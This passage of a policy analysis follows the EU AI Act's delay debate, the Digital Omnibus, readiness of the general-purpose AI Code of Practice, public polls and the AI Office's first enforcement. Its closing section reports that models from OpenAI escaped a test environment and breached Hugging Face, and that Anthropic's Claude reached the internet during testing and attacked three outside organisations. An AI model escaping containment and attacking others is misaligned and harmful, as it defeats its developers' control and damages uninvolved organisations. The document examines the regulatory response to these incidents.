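That letter, the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) from EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, is dated 9 July, the day before the Code appeared. Forty-three organisations and nine individuals signed it, including Amnesty International, Access Now and BEUC. They opposed delaying or reopening the Act and asked the Commission to concentrate on enforcing it. They saw no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary, and they warned that even "targeted changes" could lead to broader ones, as they thought had happened when the EU simplified its sustainability laws. FLI did not sign the letter, but The Future Society, a separate organisation, did.

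Because the signatories opposed any delay to the Act, they also opposed a pause for GPAI models. They shared one complaint with FLI's representative, that industry had too much influence over the Code. But their letter is mainly about fundamental rights and consumer protection. They would have objected just as strongly to a delay of the high-risk rules, while FLI did not argue separately for keeping the dates of those rules.

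By early 2026 the debate had moved to the text of the Omnibus, and the difference became clearer. BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made six recommendations, none about the duties of GPAI providers. BEUC defended the registration of systems that companies exempt from the high-risk rules, because otherwise outsiders could not see how often companies use the exemption. It wanted companies to stay responsible for their staff's AI literacy, and it objected to lighter rules for mid-sized firms because a hiring or credit tool from such a firm can affect very many people.

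The consumer group BEUC asked the legislators to reconsider delaying the high-risk rules. It feared the deadlines might slip again, so it wanted any extension to be unconditional, limited in time and non-renewable, which in practice meant fixed dates. The lobby group CCIA Europe also wanted fixed dates, because it feared a deadline might arrive too early.

Other groups rejected the Omnibus entirely. Forty organisations, not including FLI, signed Amnesty International's *Safeguard the AI Act*, an open letter sent shortly before the final negotiations. They objected that the Commission had published no impact assessment and had not consulted the public adequately. They also opposed weaker registration rules, the Parliament's plans for AI in medical devices, and changes that would make it harder for the public bodies that protect fundamental rights to request documents from companies.

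In June 2026 EDRi and eight other groups, not including FLI, urged the Parliament to vote against the deal and published a joint analysis of it, *The AI Omnibus* (2026). They acknowledged some successes, such as keeping the registration duty and the fundamental rights assessments that some users of high-risk systems must carry out. But they criticised moving machinery into its own safety law, because that law is not designed to deal with discrimination or the monitoring of workers. They also said the exemption for systems already on the market rewards companies for launching products before the new deadline.

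The nine groups' broadest argument was about precedent. They said that if companies can get a law's safeguards reopened before those safeguards apply, the period for putting the law into practice becomes a second round of lawmaking. They had data protection and other digital laws in mind, but the argument could extend to GPAI models. The paper in the German register shows that someone asked to suspend the rules for these models through the Omnibus, but the legislators refused, which set the opposite precedent.

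The rights and consumer groups and FLI therefore had different aims in opposing the delay. The groups wanted to protect people whom an AI system assesses for a job, a loan or a place at a school. FLI wanted duties on the developers of the most capable models, however people later used those models. Rejecting the Omnibus would have brought the high-risk rules into force earlier, as the groups wanted, but it would not have changed the GPAI dates or given the AI Office its new powers over AI systems.

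### A model and a hiring tool under three timetables

Two examples show what was at stake for each side: a GPAI model released in September 2025 and a tool that ranks job applicants for private employers. The chief executives did not say how a pause would apply to products already on the market, so the table is based on the assumption that it would have moved every relevant date in the Act by two years.

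| Product | Original timetable | Two-year pause | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI model released in September 2025: duties apply | At release | 2 August 2029 | At release |
| The same model: Commission can enforce them | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2029 | 2 August 2026 |
| Hiring tool launched in October 2026 | Must comply at launch | Exempt unless its design changes significantly | Exempt unless its design changes significantly |
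| Hiring tool launched in January 2028 | Must comply at launch | Exempt unless its design changes significantly | Must comply at launch |

The model's date under a pause is so late because the Act gives older models extra time. The general GPAI duties would have started on 2 August 2027. A model from September 2025 would by then have counted as an older one, so its provider would have had two more years to comply, until August 2029. If a pause had moved the start of the duties but not the deadline for older models, the provider would have had to comply in August 2027. Either way, newer models would probably have replaced this one before the duties applied.

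The final law has the same effect on the hiring tool launched in October 2026 as the two-year pause would have had. The law's cutoff is 2 December 2027 and the pause's would have been 2 August 2028, so only tools launched in the eight months between them are treated differently. Makers of hiring tools therefore got most of what the chief executives had asked for, while developers of GPAI models got no delay to their duties.

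## Evidence on whether the general-purpose AI rules were ready

In July 2025 Caroli and Uuk wrote that the tools for complying with the general-purpose AI rules were ready, that leading companies already did much of what the rules require, and that the public opposed a delay. Later evidence largely supports the first two claims, but the evidence on public opinion is weaker. Caroli and Uuk did not discuss whether the AI Office had enough staff to enforce the rules, which became the main worry in 2026.

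### The Code, the guidelines and the template

Besides the Code, GPAI providers needed the Commission to issue guidelines on which models the rules cover and a template for the public summary of training data. Neither had been published when Caroli and Uuk's article appeared. Three days later, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, then at MLex, told Jahangir in *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* (2025) that he expected the guidelines within about a week, but that officials had hinted the template might miss the August date.

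The guidelines mattered well beyond the large developers because they would determine when a company that fine-tunes another firm's model (trains it further for its own purposes) becomes a provider with its own duties. Bertuzzi thought there could be thousands of such companies.

The Commission published both documents before the duties began, according to the statement in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The claim that the tools were ready was premature on 10 July but correct by 1 August. Providers had less than three weeks with the full set, very little time to change how a company documents its models, though they had a year before any fines.

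Bertuzzi said the Act allowed two years for writing the technical standards for the high-risk rules, while a good standard can take up to four, because companies and civil society groups write it in their own time and have to agree on the text. The Commission could finish its own GPAI guidelines by working faster, but it could not speed up the standards that way.

### What the signatures show

According to Uuk, more than twenty companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed the Code by July 2026. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

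Mistral's head had signed the letter asking for a pause, but by 13 July the company had announced that it would sign the Code. A company could evidently want more time and still think it could follow the Code.

The signatures are good evidence that most leading developers found the Code workable, but the companies also had other reasons to sign. Google committed to signing while warning that the rules risked slowing AI in Europe. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) suggests that many companies signed to avoid the risk of non-compliance or harm to their reputation. Bertuzzi said that the Commission pressured companies to sign and that staying out meant "putting a target on your back". The Commission also offered signatories some leniency at first.

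A signature also does not show that a company complies, and until August 2026 the AI Office could not compel companies to provide the information it needed to check.

Meta's refusal to sign the Code is weak evidence that the rules came too early. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code's "over-reach" would throttle the most advanced models in Europe. He was objecting to the Code's requirements, and more time would not have resolved that objection. xAI's decision to sign only the safety chapter, the part closest to FLI's concerns, suggests that it found that chapter easier to accept than the other two.

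### How far existing safety frameworks went

Caroli and Uuk also pointed to the safety frameworks that companies had published before the rules applied. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, a brief for the think tank interface, confirm that these frameworks resemble what the Code requires. Developers of the most capable models must keep a document setting out how they will identify, assess and reduce serious risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic already had such documents.

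The Code is more demanding, however. A company must define in advance what level of risk it will not accept, and test for specified risks at set points in a model's development. It must then compare the results with its thresholds and decide whether to release the model, add safeguards or stop. Soder and Prović describe the voluntary Seoul summit commitments as high-level, with no oversight and no specific guidance on how to carry them out. Having a framework gave some companies a head start, but it did not mean they already met the Code's requirements.

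It is also unclear how many companies had this head start. The Code's drafters expected the safety chapter to cover 5 to 15 providers at any time. Soder and Prović counted about 33 models above the Act's computing threshold in July 2025. The two figures are not directly comparable because one provider can have several models, but Soder and Prović treat the difference as a sign that the threshold applied more widely than intended. A provider with a model above the threshold but no framework would have had much more to do by August.

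### The polls on public support

Caroli and Uuk did not name the surveys behind their claim about public opinion in France, Germany and Spain. The most likely source is a YouGov poll of the same three countries, released a week earlier. People vs Big Tech, one of the two campaign groups that commissioned the poll, published the results in *Large majority of French, German and Spanish public back tough EU stance* (2025).

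About two-thirds of respondents said Europe should enforce its laws on Big Tech companies even if this damaged relations with Donald Trump. The published results do not mention the AI Act or its dates. The groups released the results during a dispute over whether the EU would exempt American companies from its digital competition law, and much of their statement is about breaking up Google's advertising business.

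The mention of Trump could have lowered support by naming a drawback of enforcement. It could also have raised support, because most respondents in each country took a negative view of technology executives' relations with Trump, and some may have welcomed the chance to defy him. Support was lower on a plainer question, where 47% in Germany, 42% in France and 38% in Spain called enforcement too relaxed. Very few called it too rigorous. These figures fall short of a majority in all three countries, although Corlin (2025) reported for Euronews that majorities wanted stricter enforcement.

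Two other polls are closer to the subject. In one, YouGov asked people in seven EU countries in autumn 2025 to choose between effective regulation, "even if this slows down the development of AI", and free development with less regulation. Majorities in all seven countries chose regulation. The word "effective" probably raised that support, since few people would favour ineffective rules, and the question did not specify which rules or when they should apply. FLI could not have relied on this poll in July, because YouGov (2025) did the German interviews in September and October.

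The other poll dates from November 2023, when negotiators were still deciding whether the Act should cover foundation models, an earlier term for roughly the same thing as GPAI models. *Polling Shows Europeans Want Legal Requirements for AI Development*, published by the campaign group ControlAI, reported "decisive support" for regulating the models and their creators. This poll is the closest to FLI's own cause, but it was published before the Act's dates were set.

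| Poll | Fieldwork | Sample | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for People vs Big Tech and WeMove Europe | 5–16 June 2025 | France 2,070; Germany 2,323; Spain 2,077 | Enforcing laws on Big Tech despite harm to relations with Trump | About two-thirds for, 13–14% against |
| YouGov, seven countries | Germany: 23 September–1 October 2025 | Germany: 1,001 | Effective AI regulation or free development | 55–73% for regulation, 11–20% for free development |
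| YouGov, published by ControlAI | 21–28 November 2023 | France 1,095; Germany 1,136; Spain 1,110; Italy 1,052 | Regulating foundation models and their creators | "Decisive support", according to ControlAI |

The polls all show that many more Europeans want firm regulation of technology than oppose it. They do not show what people thought of the August 2025 date, and many people probably had no opinion on it. The Decoder reported that 72% of the 1,001 Germans in a Forsa survey had never heard of the AI Act.

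### Companies' experience and the legal critiques

The best evidence on how companies experienced the Act comes from *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study written for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, with support from the German AI Association. The researchers interviewed 15 companies, associations and civil society groups in September and October 2025, and held a workshop with 15 participants. They chose the organisations to cover a range of sizes and sectors, including banking, health care and manufacturing. Such interviews can show what difficulties companies run into, but not how common or expensive they are.

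Most interviewees supported the Act's aims. SAP preferred one European law to 27 national ones. The complaints were mainly about putting the Act into practice, and many concerned the high-risk rules:

- Tiplu, which makes medical software, did not know who would audit it, because nobody had yet designated a body to do so. It was unsure what to prepare now and what to postpone.
- The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlapped by about 90% with risk rules that German banks already follow.
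- Several companies called the deadlines impractical, and some worried about guidance that appears shortly before the rules apply.

The last complaint could fairly apply to the GPAI guidelines too. But one interviewee, Maria Zerhusen of the recruitment technology company Empion, drew the distinction between the two sets of rules on which FLI's argument depends. She said the AI Office was ready to start work while many member states still had no supervisory authority. She also said her company had begun preparing early and that the requirements were "by no means unfeasible". So at least one company in hiring, one of the Act's high-risk areas, thought it could comply without the finished standards.

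The study's chapter on deadlines covers the high-risk and transparency rules. On GPAI providers, Hacker and colleagues discuss open-source models and regular review of the Code, and they want a robust enforcement system in the long term.

The legal paper *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the delay only gave Brussels more time and left the problems with the high-risk rules unsolved. It contends that the Act overregulates and asks too much of high-risk systems, and it calls the changes in the Omnibus "more cosmetic than real". Rights groups also opposed the Omnibus, but because they wanted to keep the requirements that Raposo considers excessive.

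Bertuzzi had raised a related doubt in July 2025. He suggested that negotiators need a deadline to agree on a standard when so much money is at stake, and that a postponement may leave them in the same position a year later. It won't be clear whether he was right until closer to December 2027.

In *The Digital Omnibus on AI, Legislative Legitimacy*, Casey and Colonna (2026) ask why the EU moved so urgently to amend a law less than two years old. They point to competing pressures to regulate AI first, to lead in developing it, and to keep the law up to date with the technology. They conclude that the Omnibus puts political and practical considerations above legal and cultural ones. Their argument concerns the legitimacy of the change and does not depend on whether the GPAI rules were ready.

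### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

In July 2025 the AI Office was not ready to police the most capable models. Bertuzzi said the Commission had spent almost a year looking for someone to manage its AI safety unit and still had no lead scientist. Soder and Prović named the Office's capacity and technical expertise as the first challenge for the Code.

By July 2026 the Office had grown to more than 125 staff, according to Uuk, who wrote that it would expand to over 140 and that a panel of 60 independent experts would advise it. About 40 of the staff work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. The regulation on how the Office evaluates models and conducts cases that may lead to fines entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the Office's enforcement powers began, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

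The Commission used the new powers within weeks. In late August the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said it had demanded information from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission did not name the companies. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. The year without fines therefore seems to have been of some use to the regulator as well as the companies.

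Critics thought this was too little. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarised two of their complaints on 6 October. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, had told POLITICO that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The New York Times had found that shortages of staff and money were hampering enforcement.

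These complaints weaken any claim that the whole system was ready, but they are a poor argument for pausing the duties. A two-year pause would have given the Office more time to recruit but left it with no GPAI duties to enforce in the summer of 2026, when the first serious test came.

### The agents that broke out of tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

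This is the clearest case in which the enforcement date made a practical difference. Before August, the Office would have had to rely on what the companies chose to provide.

The European Commission said it convened its expert panel on 9 October for a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests covered security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. In a speech in Dublin five days later, she also mentioned outside evaluation and monitoring how people use the models. According to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026), she considered the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents.

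Some lawyers disagree. The Act exempts research, and generally also testing before a model's release, and both incidents happened during tests. If the exemption covers them, the companies may not have broken any duty under the Act, however serious the consequences were for the organisations attacked.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the opposing view from people familiar with the Commission's plans, who told Bloomberg that the incidents could show a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. The Code, which both OpenAI and Anthropic signed, gives this view some support because it calls for risk assessments at set points throughout development. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act to activities the Act doesn't cover.

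The dispute shows that the general-purpose AI rules could start on time, with the Code of Practice finished and most companies signed up, and still not clearly cover a dangerous model that its developer has not yet released. The argument about dates did not address this gap. A pause would not have closed it, and the Omnibus left it open.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations of both companies that month, though this could be delayed until January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies. A formal case would probably force the Commission to decide how far the research exemption extends.
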